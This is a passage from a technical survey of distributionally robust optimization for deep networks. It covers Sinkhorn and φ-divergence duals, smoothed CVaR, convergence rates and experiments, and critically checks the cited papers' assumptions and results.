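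Sinkhorn DRO was tested on stock-keeping, portfolio choice and image classification, with 200 trials per setting. In the first two tasks, it did better on new data than ERM and than DRO with KL or Wasserstein balls. The KL method sometimes did worse than ERM.

For the image tests, they extracted features from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet with a pretrained ResNet-18 network and trained only a linear classifier on top, at a fixed γ. The classifier's error rate rose more slowly than those of the other methods under PGD attacks and under random noise. The problem is convex in the trained weights, which fits the theorem, but the experiments don't test the method on training a deep network. They report that their heuristic for the Wasserstein baselines didn't produce satisfactory classifiers, so the comparison with Wasserstein DRO is weak here.

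### Non-convex losses

Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drop convexity and boundedness. They fix γ and replace the KL penalty in the Sinkhorn distance with a general φ-divergence. Their dual has one extra number s for each example:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ min over s of { s + γω·E_ν[φ*((ℓ(θ; z) − γ·c(z, zᵢ) − s)/(γω))] }

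Here φ*(y), the convex conjugate of φ, is the largest value of ty − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. For the KL divergence, solving for s recovers the log-mean-exp. For the chi-squared divergence, φ*(y) = ¼·max(0, y + 2)² − 1, and points whose penalised loss is far enough below s get no weight.

This form helps because the expectation is no longer inside a logarithm. For a given s, an average over draws is an unbiased estimate of the expectation, so the only bias comes from error in s. The algorithm draws one training example, runs stochastic gradient descent on its s, and then takes a gradient step on θ. That step can treat s as fixed, just as training with the transport penalty treats the worst point as fixed.

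The theorem assumes that ℓ is smooth in θ with constant L_θθ and that its gradient in θ never exceeds G. It also assumes that the loss and the transport cost have bounded variance over the draws, that the sampling error in the derivative with respect to s has light tails, and that φ* is smooth with some constant M. The smoothness constant in the analysis is then

L_θθ + G²·M/(γω)

and the squared gradient falls like 1/√T after T steps on θ. Reaching a gradient of size ε therefore takes about ε⁻⁴ steps, the usual rate for non-convex stochastic gradient descent.

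That count leaves out the inner loop. The theorem sets the inner loop's accuracy to about 1/√T, which is of order ε². With the stated batch sizes, each step on θ needs about ε⁻⁸ draws, so the total is of order ε⁻¹². This is probably far more than necessary, since s is a single number and the problem in s is convex, but the published analysis doesn't establish a smaller total.

A more basic problem is that the KL divergence doesn't satisfy the assumption on φ*, although Yang, Zhou and Lu list it as an example alongside chi-squared. Chi-squared satisfies the assumption with M = ½. The conjugate of the KL divergence is exp(y − 1), whose curvature grows without limit, so no finite M exists. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't cover the standard Sinkhorn distance. A proof for that case would need a further condition that keeps the argument of φ* bounded above.

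They trained logistic regression on CIFAR-10 and trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. The table gives LeNet's accuracy in per cent. The momentum attack is an iterated gradient attack that averages its directions over steps.

| Attack | Size | Sinkhorn | φ-divergence | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| One gradient step | 0.3 | 89.5 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| PGD, limit per pixel | 0.05 | 85.1 | 81.9 | 57.5 |
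| PGD, limit per pixel | 0.35 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Momentum | 0.4 | 72.1 | 50.6 | 16.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest PGD attack left the Sinkhorn classifier with 58.8% accuracy, compared with 27.0% for the φ-divergence method and 9.5% for ERM.

The attacks look weak. Making the PGD attack on LeNet seven times as large lowered each method's accuracy by only two or three points, and an effective attack that can change every pixel by 0.35 should leave a network trained by ERM with less than 54.6% accuracy. Under PGD with a Euclidean limit, the Sinkhorn network scored 85.39% at all three attack sizes. Yang, Zhou and Lu write that they generated the adversarial examples "during model initialization", which suggests that the attacks targeted untrained weights. If so, the table measures resistance to a fixed set of distorted images.

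The baselines are also easy to beat on this test because ERM and φ-divergence training use only the original inputs, while Sinkhorn training uses many perturbed ones. Neither this comparison nor the image tests of Wang and colleagues include a network trained on the same noise without the reweighting, which would show how much the adversary contributes.

### When γ approaches zero

Liu and colleagues object that the Sinkhorn dual becomes badly behaved at small γ, because γ appears in the denominator of the exponent. In the earlier example with loss θu, if both choices of u have the same transport cost, the curvature at zero is now 1/(γω). With ω = 0.1, this is 20 at γ = 0.5 and 2,000 at γ = 0.005. The number of samples that multilevel Monte Carlo needs can also grow exponentially in 1/γ. Wang and colleagues avoid these problems in their convergence result by assuming that the best γ is at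 least some known positive number.

The slope of the dual in γ shows when that assumption is reasonable. It equals

b − ω·(1/n) Σ KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the reweighted noise at the current γ. As γ falls, Pᵢ concentrates on the inputs with the highest loss. If there is only one such input and the noise is continuous, the divergence grows without limit, so the slope turns negative and the best γ is positive. But this doesn't give one lower bound for all weights. A network whose last layer is zero has the same loss on every input, the divergence is then zero, and the best γ is zero for any positive b.

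Every γ gives a valid upper bound on the Sinkhorn worst-case risk, so restricting γ to values above a chosen limit can only loosen the bound. Fixing γ makes γω constant, which removes the problem entirely, but training then determines the radius, as with the transport penalty.

Liu and colleagues use a temperature τ that doesn't depend on γ, so γ can reach zero without harm. Their smoothness constants still grow like 1/τ as τ falls, and τ must fall for the method to solve the Wasserstein problem. The advantage is that the user sets the schedule for τ, whereas in the Sinkhorn dual, optimising γ can lower the temperature unexpectedly.

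The two approaches also combine. If the adversary's objective carries a penalty of τ times the KL divergence and the transport constraint carries the entropy weight ω, the same derivation gives a log-mean-exp with temperature

τ + γω

Setting τ = 0 gives the Sinkhorn dual, and setting ω = 0 gives the smoothed Wasserstein dual. When τ > 0, the temperature stays positive even at γ = 0. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick study such modified problems in *Regularization for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (2022). According to Wang and colleagues, that paper's duality theorem covers regularisers other than entropy, but it requires a continuous loss, a compact data space and a distribution strictly inside the constraint, and it comes without an algorithm.

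Some robust-training software, including the skwdro library, now uses entropic smoothing. Liu and colleagues note that its developers distinguish the regularised problem from the original Wasserstein problem and don't claim to solve the original.

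## Smoothed objectives that reweight training examples

When the adversary can only reweight the training examples, as in a KL or chi-squared ball, training needs no search over inputs. One can compute the worst weights exactly from the n training losses, whatever the network. But computing n losses at every step takes too long, and a small batch gives a biased estimate of the worst-case loss.

### A dual with one extra number

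Most methods for deep networks fix a penalty λ on the divergence instead of a radius ρ, much as Sinha and colleagues fix γ. Write ℓᵢ for ℓ(θ; zᵢ), and wᵢ = n·pᵢ for the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of example i. The penalised worst-case risk is

Ψ(θ) = max over w of (1/n) Σ [wᵢ·ℓᵢ − λ·φ(wᵢ)]

where no wᵢ is negative and their average is 1.

Now add η·(1 − average of the wᵢ) to this objective, for some number η. The new term is zero for all allowed weights, so dropping the requirement on the average can only raise the maximum. Without that requirement the adversary can choose each weight separately, and the best choice for example i contributes λ·φ*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ), where φ* is the convex conjugate from the previous section. Every η therefore gives an upper bound, and by duality the smallest one is exact:

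Ψ(θ) = min over η of J(θ, η)
where J(θ, η) = η + (1/n) Σ λ·φ*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ)

Training minimises J over θ and η together. The adversary's weight for example i is the derivative of φ* at (ℓᵢ − η)/λ, so the weight never falls as the loss rises. The derivative of J with respect to η is 1 minus the average weight. It is zero at the optimal η, so the weights there average 1 again.

For the KL divergence, take φ(t) = t log t − t + 1. This gives the same divergence as t log t, because the weights average 1. Its conjugate is exp(y) − 1. Setting the slope in η to zero and substituting gives

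Ψ(θ) = λ·log((1/n) Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ))

Suppose three examples have losses 0.1, 0.2 and 3, with a mean of 1.1. At λ = 1, the adversary gives them weights of about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The objective is the reweighted loss, 2.70, minus the KL penalty, 0.69, which equals 2.01.

This formula is also a log-mean-exp, but it averages over training examples instead of perturbations, and it is exact at every λ instead of approximating a maximum.

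The chi-squared divergence reacts less sharply to high losses. With φ(t) = (t − 1)², the weights rise linearly with the loss, and as long as none reaches zero,

Ψ(θ) = average loss + (variance of the losses)/(4λ)

At λ = 1, the three examples have shares of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.65, and the objective is 1.55. At λ = 0.5, the share of the easiest example reaches zero.

### CVaR and its kink

Another adversary may multiply the weight of any example by at most 1/α, with no further penalty. It does best by putting all the weight on the worst fraction α of the examples, and their average loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the dual, φ is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it, its conjugate is max(0, y)/α, and λ cancels:

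CVaR(θ) = min over η of { η + (1/(αn)) Σ max(0, ℓᵢ − η) }

The best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α of examples from the rest. When an example's loss rises above η, its weight jumps from 0 to 1/α, which puts a kink in the objective. For instance, if two examples have losses θ and −θ and α is one half, the CVaR is |θ|, which has a kink at θ = 0.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the conjugate with

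φ*(y) = (1/α)·log(1 − α + α·exp(y))

Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1/α, so the cap on the weights still holds. The slope changes at a rate of at most 1/(4α). In the two-example problem, the best η is zero and the objective becomes 2λ·log cosh(θ/(2λ)), which is the smoothed |θ| from an earlier section with τ = 2λ.

The smoothed value lies below the CVaR by at most

(λ/α)·[α·log(1/α) + (1 − α)·log(1/(1 − α))]

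Jin and colleagues use α = 0.02 and λ = 0.1 in their experiments, which makes this 0.49. The gap shrinks to zero as λ does, but the bound on the curvature grows like 1/λ.

The convergence theory below applies only when the slope of φ* changes at a rate of at most M. Chi-squared and the smoothed CVaR meet this condition, but plain KL does not, as the previous section showed. Jin and colleagues leave the plain KL case open. KL with weights capped at 1/α also meets the condition, because its conjugate follows exp(y) − 1 only until the slope reaches 1/α and is linear after that.

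(Their list of conjugates contains two slips that later papers repeat. It pairs the chi-squared function ½(t − 1)² with the conjugate of (t − 1)², and it writes the capped KL conjugate as the smaller of the exponential and the straight line. The line is tangent to the exponential, so it is the smaller one everywhere.)

### Why small batches mislead

The obvious training method, which computes the worst-case weights for each batch's losses and uses the weighted gradient, has the same downward bias as sampling perturbations. For the three losses above, the expected objective is 1.1 with batches of one, which amounts to ERM, and 1.63 with batches of two, well below 2.01. The gradient is similarly biased towards the easy examples.

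With CVaR at α = 0.02, a random batch of 128 contains on average 2.56 of the worst 2% of examples, and about 7.5% of batches contain none. The batch calculation still puts all the weight on the batch's own worst two or three examples. According to *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues), Levy and colleagues (2020) worked out the size of the resulting bias for chi-squared and CVaR, using batch sizes that don't depend on the size of the training set.

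The extra variable η removes the bias, as s did in the Sinkhorn dual, because J is a plain average over examples for fixed θ and η. The program compares each loss with η, which it carries over from earlier batches, instead of with the other losses in the batch.

The weights are wrong until η reaches its best value. If η is 1.1 in the KL example, the weight factors are 0.37, 0.41 and 6.69, which average 2.49 instead of 1. The slope of J in η is −1.49, so gradient descent raises η towards its best value of 2.01.

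This slope also shows how much the error matters. Changing η never moves two weights in opposite directions, so the average error in the weights equals the error in their average, which is the size of the slope. If no example's loss gradient in θ is longer than G, then

‖∇Ψ(θ)‖ ≤ ‖∇_θ J(θ, η)‖ + G·|∂J/∂η|

A point where both terms on the right are small is therefore nearly stationary for the penalised worst-case risk itself, even if η is not exact.

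### Curvature and noise that grow with the gradient

An unbiased gradient is not enough for the standard convergence proof, which also needs a fixed limit on the curvature and on the gradient noise. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the individual loss satisfies both limits and J satisfies neither. The loss is

θ²·(1 ± 1/(θ² + 1))²

with either sign equally likely. Its smoothness constant is 8, and the variances of both the loss and its gradient are bounded. With the chi-squared divergence, λ = 1 and η = 0, J grows like θ⁴/4, so its curvature grows like 3θ² and the variance of its stochastic gradient like 4θ². (This loss also has an unbounded slope, which their theorem excludes, but bounding the slope doesn't restore the fixed limits.)

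The cause is the weights. The gradient of J in θ is the average of wᵢ·∇ℓᵢ, and a change in θ affects it in two ways. The loss gradients change by at most L_θθ per unit, and the weights multiply this change, so it contributes up to L_θθ times the average weight. The weights change by at most MG/λ per unit, which contributes up to MG²/λ. Since the average weight is 1 minus the slope in η, the gradient in θ changes per unit of distance by at most

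L_θθ·(1 + |∂J/∂η|) + MG²/λ

A similar calculation covers the noise. If the losses have variance σ² over the examples, the weights have variance at most (Mσ/λ)², and the mean squared length of one example's gradient in θ is at most

G²·[(1 + |∂J/∂η|)² + M²σ²/λ²]

Both limits are large only when the slope in η is large. Jin and colleagues replace that slope with the length of the whole gradient, after rescaling η by G, and obtain two conditions on J. The first, generalised smoothness, says that the gradient changes per unit of distance by at most

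K₀ + K₁·‖∇J‖, with K₀ = L_θθ + 2MG²/λ and K₁ = L_θθ/G

The second, affine variance, says that the variance of the stochastic gradient is at most Λ² + Γ²·‖∇J‖² for some constants Λ and Γ.

### Normalised steps with momentum

The curvature may also be large where the gradient is large, so an ordinary gradient step can overshoot. For example, gradient descent on θ⁴/4 with a step size of 0.1 goes from θ = 5 to −7.5 and then to 34.7. Steps of fixed length 0.1 go to 4.9, 4.8 and so on, and stay within 0.1 of the minimum after about 50 steps.

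Fixed-length steps have a weakness of their own. Suppose the true slope is 1.2, but a fifth of the batches report a slope of 10 and the rest report −1. After normalisation, four steps in five go the wrong way. Reweighted objectives tend to produce noise of this kind, because a few hard examples carry most of the gradient. The algorithm therefore averages the batch gradients g before it normalises:

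m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g
(θ, η) ← (θ, η) − s·m/‖m‖

The momentum m averages roughly the last 1/(1 − β) batches. A step reliably lowers J if the error in m is less than half the length of the true gradient. To reach gradients of size ε, the choices follow in turn:

1. Averaging shrinks the noise in proportion to √(1 − β), so 1 − β must be of order ε².
2. The weights must not move far while m collects its average, or the old gradients become misleading. This limits s/(1 − β) to order ε, and hence s to order ε³.
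3. Each step lowers J by about s times the gradient, which is of order ε⁴ as long as the gradient exceeds ε. The algorithm therefore needs at most about ε⁻⁴ steps.

The batch size stays constant, so the number of example gradients is also of order ε⁻⁴. This is the best possible order for ordinary smooth non-convex problems with noisy gradients. For small ε, the bound doesn't depend on K₁ or Γ, but it grows like λ⁻³, so halving λ can require eight times as many gradients.

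Plain stochastic gradient descent is enough for the smoothed CVaR, because no weight exceeds 1/α and the curvature and noise have fixed limits. The bound grows only like 1/λ, but it also grows like α⁻³, which is 125,000 at α = 0.02.

The constants don't match common practice. The corollary for the robust objective sets the batch size at 4,096. With Γ² = 8, as printed in the noise lemma, the general theorem would require a batch size of only 512. The experiments used 128.

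### Updating η first

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large-Scale Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the slope of J in η separately, so that the curvature in θ depends on that slope rather than on the whole gradient. In η, J is smooth in the ordinary sense and the gradient noise has bounded variance. The paper calls the smoothness condition partially generalised smoothness and the noise condition partially affine variance.

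This makes the proofs much shorter. The bound on gradient steps from the first section implies that the squared slope in η is at most 2L_η times the gap between J and its lowest value, where L_η is the smoothness constant in η. Gradient descent that updates η and then θ never raises J, so the slope in η stays below a limit set by the starting point. The curvature in θ is then bounded too, and descent with exact gradients and constant step sizes needs about ε⁻² steps.

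With random batches, they use double stochastic gradient descent with clipping (D-SGD-C), which caps the length of each step on θ. It takes about ε⁻² steps with batches of order ε⁻², so it processes on the order of ε⁻⁴ examples in total. At ε = 0.01, each batch contains 10,000 examples times a constant. Jin and colleagues instead keep the batch size fixed and average over time.

A second algorithm, D-Spider-C, lowers the total to order ε⁻³. It occasionally estimates the gradient from a large batch. In between, it computes the gradients of a smaller batch at the current and previous weights and adds the difference to the estimate. Because the weights have barely moved, the two gradients share most of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels it.

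That saving may be hard to obtain in practice. Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* that such variance reduction is usually ineffective for deep networks, because data augmentation and batch normalisation disrupt the fixed sum of losses it relies on. However, Zhang and colleagues report that their algorithms outperformed normalised momentum on several tasks.

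### Keeping the radius fixed

With a fixed λ, training determines the radius ρ, as it does with the transport penalty. To fix ρ instead, one adds λρ to J and minimises over λ as well. The best λ can be zero. With three training examples, for instance, once ρ reaches 2 the chi-squared ball includes distributions that put all their weight on one example, so the divergence no longer constrains the adversary. J loses its smoothness as λ approaches zero.

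Zhang and colleagues restrict λ to values above a small λ₀. This is the same as subtracting a penalty of λ₀ times the divergence from the expected loss that the adversary maximizes over the ball, then adding λ₀ρ to the maximum. The penalty is at most λ₀ρ, so the resulting objective exceeds the worst-case risk by at most λ₀ρ. A smaller λ₀ gives a better approximation but a less smooth objective.

They assume that the loss lies between 0 and a bound B, and they use the Cressie–Read family of divergences,

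φ(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)), with 1 < k ≤ 2

where k = 2 gives half the chi-squared divergence and k close to 1 nearly gives KL. For these divergences J is convex in λ and η, even when the loss is not convex in θ. Their algorithm, SFK-DRO, alternates a gradient step on θ with a Frank–Wolfe step on (λ, η), which moves part of the way towards the corner of the allowed rectangle that the current gradient favours.

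Convexity also allows a stronger stopping condition than a small gradient. The gradient in θ must be at most ε, and the objective must be within ε of its minimum over λ and η. Using an existing method to optimise all the variables jointly would take about ε^(−3k*−5) gradient evaluations, where k* = k/(k − 1). For chi-squared, k* = 2, which gives ε^(−11). The paper proves a faster rate for SFK-DRO, still polynomial in 1/ε, and states that an earlier method for a fixed KL radius needs an exponential number of steps.

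### Adding differential privacy

Reweighting raises the influence of individual examples, which is a problem when the examples are private records. Differential privacy limits how much replacing one record can change the probability of any training outcome. At privacy level κ (usually written ε, which stands for accuracy here), the replacement can multiply that probability by at most exp(κ) and then add at most a small number δ.

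Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, clip the gradients and gradient differences of a Spider method and add Gaussian noise to them. One version, DP Double-SPIDER, updates η and θ in turn. The other, DP Recursive-SPIDER, handles KL through the log-mean-exp formula, with a running estimate of the average inside the logarithm. For a network with d weights, both leave an expected gradient of order

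(√(d·log(1/δ))/(nκ))^(2/3)

up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best known result for private ERM with non-convex losses. Unlike the other rates, it depends on the amount of data, and longer training can't push the guarantee lower. With a million weights, 50,000 examples, κ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expression is about 0.17 before constants.

The theory for DP Double-SPIDER assumes that the loss lies between 0 and a bound U. The argument of φ* then stays between −U/λ and U/λ, so φ* needs to be well behaved only on that interval. KL meets this requirement, but its weight factors can be as large as exp(U/λ), which is about 22,000 for U = 10 and λ = 1.

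The table compares the guarantees. All of them assume that the loss has a bounded slope and curvature in θ.

| Algorithm | Objective | Further assumptions | What the theorem bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, normalised momentum | Fixed λ | Bounded variance of the loss; smooth φ* | Gradient of Ψ | ε⁻⁴ |
| Jin and colleagues, plain SGD | Smoothed CVaR, fixed λ | None | Gradient of Ψ | ε⁻⁴ |
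| Zhang and colleagues, D-SGD-C | Fixed λ | As for normalised momentum | Gradient of Ψ | ε⁻⁴ |
| Zhang and colleagues, D-Spider-C | Fixed λ | As for normalised momentum | Gradient of Ψ | ε⁻³ |
| Zhang and colleagues, SFK-DRO | Fixed ρ, with λ ≥ λ₀ | Bounded loss; Cressie–Read with 1 < k ≤ 2 | Gradient in θ, and distance from the best λ and η | Polynomial in 1/ε |
| Xu and colleagues, DP Double-SPIDER | Fixed λ, private | Bounded loss; smooth φ* on the resulting range | Gradient of Ψ | (√(d·log(1/δ))/(nκ))^(2/3) |

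### Experiments on imbalanced data

Jin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on two imbalanced datasets. In the first, the network estimated people's ages from 160,000 photographs of faces. The ages ran from 15 to 75, but two thirds of the people were between 18 and 30. The second was a version of CIFAR-10 with between 1,425 and 4,985 training images per class. The researchers set λ to 0.1, β to 0.9 and α to 0.02, and tuned each method's learning rate for speed.

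On the age task with a chi-squared penalty, normalised momentum converged after 25 epochs (passes through the data), while ordinary SGD had not converged after 100. Training on the plain CVaR gave a curve with many spikes. Training on the smoothed CVaR ended with a lower plain CVaR, and on the age task it worked with a learning rate 20 times as large. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the average taken over the ten classes.

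| Objective and optimiser | Average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, SGD with momentum | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| Chi-squared, normalised momentum | 73.5 | 49.8 |
| CVaR | 55.5 | 35.4 |
| Smoothed CVaR | 67.3 | 37.2 |

In every case, the worst class was the one with the fewest training images. Smoothing raised the average by almost 12 points but the worst class by less than 2, even though CVaR is meant to protect the worst cases. At α = 0.02, only about one example in 50 contributes to the plain CVaR gradient, so part of the gain probably comes from learning from more of the data. The comparison supports the claim that normalisation and smoothing help to minimise these objectives, but it includes no network trained by ERM, so it does not show whether the objectives themselves help the rare classes.

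### Sampling hard examples more often

The gradient of the KL objective is the average of the per-example loss gradients under the adversary's weights. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren, 2020) therefore draws each example with probability proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ) and takes ordinary gradient steps on the examples drawn. Computing these probabilities requires all n losses, so the program stores each example's most recent loss and updates it whenever that example is drawn.

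The stored losses can be out of date. At λ = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in a stored loss changes the sampling probability by a factor of about e⁵, or 148. To correct for this, the algorithm can multiply an example's gradient by exp((new loss − stored loss)/λ), within fixed limits. Easy examples must keep some chance of selection, partly so that their stored losses get updated. When the loss of a hard example falls, the sampling probabilities of all the others rise.

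Their convergence theorem covers ReLU networks, which the other theorems in this section exclude. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, training without the correction factor reaches a gradient of size ε in finitely many steps with high probability. Such proofs usually require widths and learning rates far from those used in practice.

An experiment on MNIST kept only 1% of the training images of the digit 3. At λ = 0.1, weighted sampling beat ERM by more than 15 percentage points on that digit. The test curves became unstable at this λ and below, even though the training loss stayed stable.

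They then trained nnU-Net, a standard system for segmenting medical images, to outline brain tumours in scans from 19 institutions. The table gives results on 125 test cases at λ = 0.01. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, with 100 for a perfect match. The spread is the interquartile range over cases.

| Region | ERM, mean Dice | ERM, spread | Weighted, mean Dice | Weighted, spread |
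|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 73.0 | 15.6 | 74.5 | 13.8 |
| Tumour core | 83.9 | 14.3 | 84.1 | 12.5 |
| Whole tumour | 90.7 | 5.4 | 90.6 | 5.9 |

The spread fell for the two harder regions and rose slightly for the easiest. For the enhancing tumour, the improvement came from fewer poor segmentations on scans from one archive. Training without momentum gave similar gains on the two harder regions. The differences are small for a sample of 125 cases, but they are in the direction the theory predicts. At λ = 0.001, mean and median scores fell below those of ERM for every region. The method added about 0.006% to the time of each training step and 2,144 bytes of memory for 268 training scans.

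### Letting the weights change gradually

Feoktistov and colleagues object to solving for the KL weights exactly. Early in training, a high loss may only mean that the network has not learned much yet. Later, the exact weights may make the network overfit outliers, such as mislabelled images. They also warn that exp(ℓ/λ) can become too large to compute when λ is small. Subtracting the largest loss from every loss before taking exponentials avoids this problem and leaves the normalized weights unchanged.

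Their optimiser, ALSO, stores the adversary's shares and moves them a little at each step. Write πᵢ for the share of example i and aᵢ for its starting share. With a step size κ, the main part of the update is

log πᵢ ← log πᵢ + κ·(ℓᵢ − λ·log(πᵢ/aᵢ))

followed by a rescaling that makes the shares sum to 1. If the losses stopped changing, the shares would settle at the exact KL solution. For losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3, with λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the share of the hardest example rises from 0.33 to 0.40 after one step and 0.76 after ten, on its way to 0.90. An example that is hard only for a few steps therefore gains little weight.

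The network's own weights follow an update based on Adam, the adaptive optimiser that most deep learning uses. Both updates also extrapolate from the last two gradients, which damps the cycling that simultaneous descent and ascent can cause. (The printed algorithm for ALSO has the wrong sign on the losses and would lower the weight of the hardest examples. The simpler algorithm from which they develop it has the right sign.)

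Feoktistov and colleagues prove that ALSO converges for smooth non-convex losses with random batches. They report that it outperformed standard training and other DRO methods on imbalanced data, tabular data, adversarial training and two forms of distributed training.

ALSO can also give one weight to a whole group of examples, such as a class or a data source. With the exact KL formula, the group's entire loss is inside the exponential, so a batch from the group gives a biased gradient. In ALSO, the group's loss enters the updates linearly, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate. A later section compares group-based reweighting with other robust methods and discusses its failure in networks that fit the training set perfectly.

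## Whether deep networks meet the conditions of the theorems

The theorems for smoothed objectives assume some combination of smooth losses, bounded gradients, bounded weights, a large enough γ and enough samples. Common image networks violate several of these conditions, which affects some theorems more than others.

### Kinks from activations, pooling and normalisation

A network with ReLUs or max-pooling is not smooth in its input or weights. A ReLU has a kink at zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring values, has one wherever two values tie for largest. The MNIST network of Sinha and colleagues has neither component. It has three convolutional layers with ELUs and one fully connected layer. Jin and colleagues prove their theorem for smooth losses but test it on the standard ResNet-18, which contains ReLUs, a max-pooling layer and batch normalisation.

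Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's values using their mean and standard deviation over the current batch. The loss on one example then depends on the other examples in the batch, whereas the theorems all assume a loss ℓ(θ; z) that depends on a single z. The output also stops depending on the scale of the preceding weights, so shrinking them to a tenth of their length leaves it unchanged but makes the gradient 10 times as long and the curvature 100 times as large. No fixed smoothness constant therefore holds for all weights near zero. Implementations add a small number to the variance, which bounds the curvature, but the bound is very large. After training, programs usually freeze the means and standard deviations, and batch normalisation becomes a linear rescaling with an offset, which causes neither problem.

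Replacing ReLUs with smooth activations restores smoothness, but the smoothness constant may be very large. For example, the function log(1 + exp(bt))/b exceeds the ReLU by at most log 2/b and has curvature of at most b/4. These bounds are 0.07 and 2.5 at b = 10, and 0.007 and 25 at b = 100. A closer approximation to the ReLU may therefore require a larger γ in the transport penalty.

There is little evidence on how much smooth activations reduce accuracy. The ELU networks of Sinha and colleagues kept high clean accuracy, but only on MNIST, which is an easy dataset. ReLUs did better than ELUs in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yang and colleagues, but both networks were trained with input noise, so the result is weak evidence about training without it.

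### Curvature that grows with the weights

Even with smooth activations, the loss of a deep network is not smooth in its weights. Consider a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, its squared loss is

(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The second derivative in w₁ is 2w₂², which has no upper bound. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) limits how fast the output's gradient can change in a feedforward network with L layers. The limit is a polynomial of degree 2L − 2 in the norms of the weights. The paper's assumptions cover sigmoids and two smoothed versions of the ReLU, GELU and SiLU. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves a similar bound for the loss but does not specify the polynomial.

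The theorem of Sinha and colleagues allows any θ but requires a single L_zz that holds for all of them. Even logistic regression does not meet this condition, because the curvature of its loss in the input can reach ‖θ‖²/4, which grows without bound as ‖θ‖ increases. With γ = 2 and half the squared distance as the cost, the inner maximization is guaranteed to be concave only while ‖θ‖ is below about 2.8. Replacing ReLUs with ELUs, as Sinha and colleagues recommend, is therefore not enough. The weights also have to stay in a bounded region, and γ has to exceed the largest curvature that occurs there.

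The theorems for reweighted examples have the same problem. Jin and colleagues assume that each loss has bounded slope and curvature in θ, but both are unbounded for the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)².

### Checking γ against the input curvature

Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training example. Their MNIST figures also roughly measure input curvature. For the 98% of images where the search was concave, the curvature was below 2γ, or about 0.74. After training with half that γ, the curvature exceeded the new limit of 0.37 for more than 10% of the data.

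These figures describe a trained network, whereas the theorem requires concavity at every training step. A check at the original example can also miss curvature at the inputs the search visits. The loss a·sin z from an earlier section has zero curvature at the example z₀ = 0, so the check would pass for any positive γ, even though the penalised loss has several peaks at γ = a/10.

Classifiers are prone to this error. With two classes, let f be the difference between the class scores and p the predicted probability of the correct class. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss includes the term p(1 − p)‖∇f‖², which for the same ∇f is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Networks are usually confident on their training images, so the curvature measured there tends to be lower than the curvature along a search path to the decision boundary. Computing the second derivatives along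 that path would be a stricter test, although still not a proof.

Piat and colleagues studied a related quantity, the steepness of the network. They used LipSDP to compute an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input. The bound fell as the training radius rose, both for their method and for PGD training. But a limit on steepness doesn't limit curvature, since a function with a small slope can still bend sharply.

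### The sampling bounds at practical settings

Piat and colleagues tested training with log-mean-exp on Avila, a dataset for identifying which of 12 scribes copied a page of a medieval Bible. Each example has 8 features of the page layout. Their network had 44,000 weights and two hidden layers of 200 ELUs each. They set τ to 10⁻⁴ and N to 5 × 10⁵, although their list of parameters gives 150,000 draws.

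At these settings, the bound on the sampling error, τ·exp(R/τ)/√N, is informative only when the range R of the loss is below about 0.0009. A network that classifies some inputs with near certainty and guesses uniformly on others has a range of at least log 12, about 2.5. Even if R were only 0.01, the bound would be about 4 × 10³⁶, although the error could not exceed 0.01.

A larger τ reduces this bound but increases the bound on the smoothing error, m·τ·log(1/τ) + 2K·r·τ. The table uses m = 8, N = 5 × 10⁵, R = 1 and 2K·r = 1.

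| τ | Bound on the smoothing error | Bound on the sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.007 | about 10⁴³³⁶ |

At τ = 0.1, the term m·τ·log(1/τ) alone is 1.84, which is more than the range of the loss. With this many draws, no τ up to 1 brings the sum of the two bounds below 1. At τ = 0.03, lowering the sampling bound to 0.1 would take about 8 × 10²⁷ draws.

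A bound that holds for all values of the weights at once is weaker still. For a network with d weights, it replaces the factor 1/√N with roughly √(d·log N/(2N)), which raises the factor from 0.0014 to 0.76 for the Avila network.

The bounds imply that the surrogate approaches the pointwise robust risk in the limit. They don't explain the outcome on Avila, where the networks trained with log-mean-exp were about as robust to perturbations as PGD-trained networks. The sampling bound even predicts the wrong trend, since at a fixed N it grows without limit as τ falls, but Piat and colleagues found that the robust loss on test data improved with smaller τ and larger N over the values they tried.

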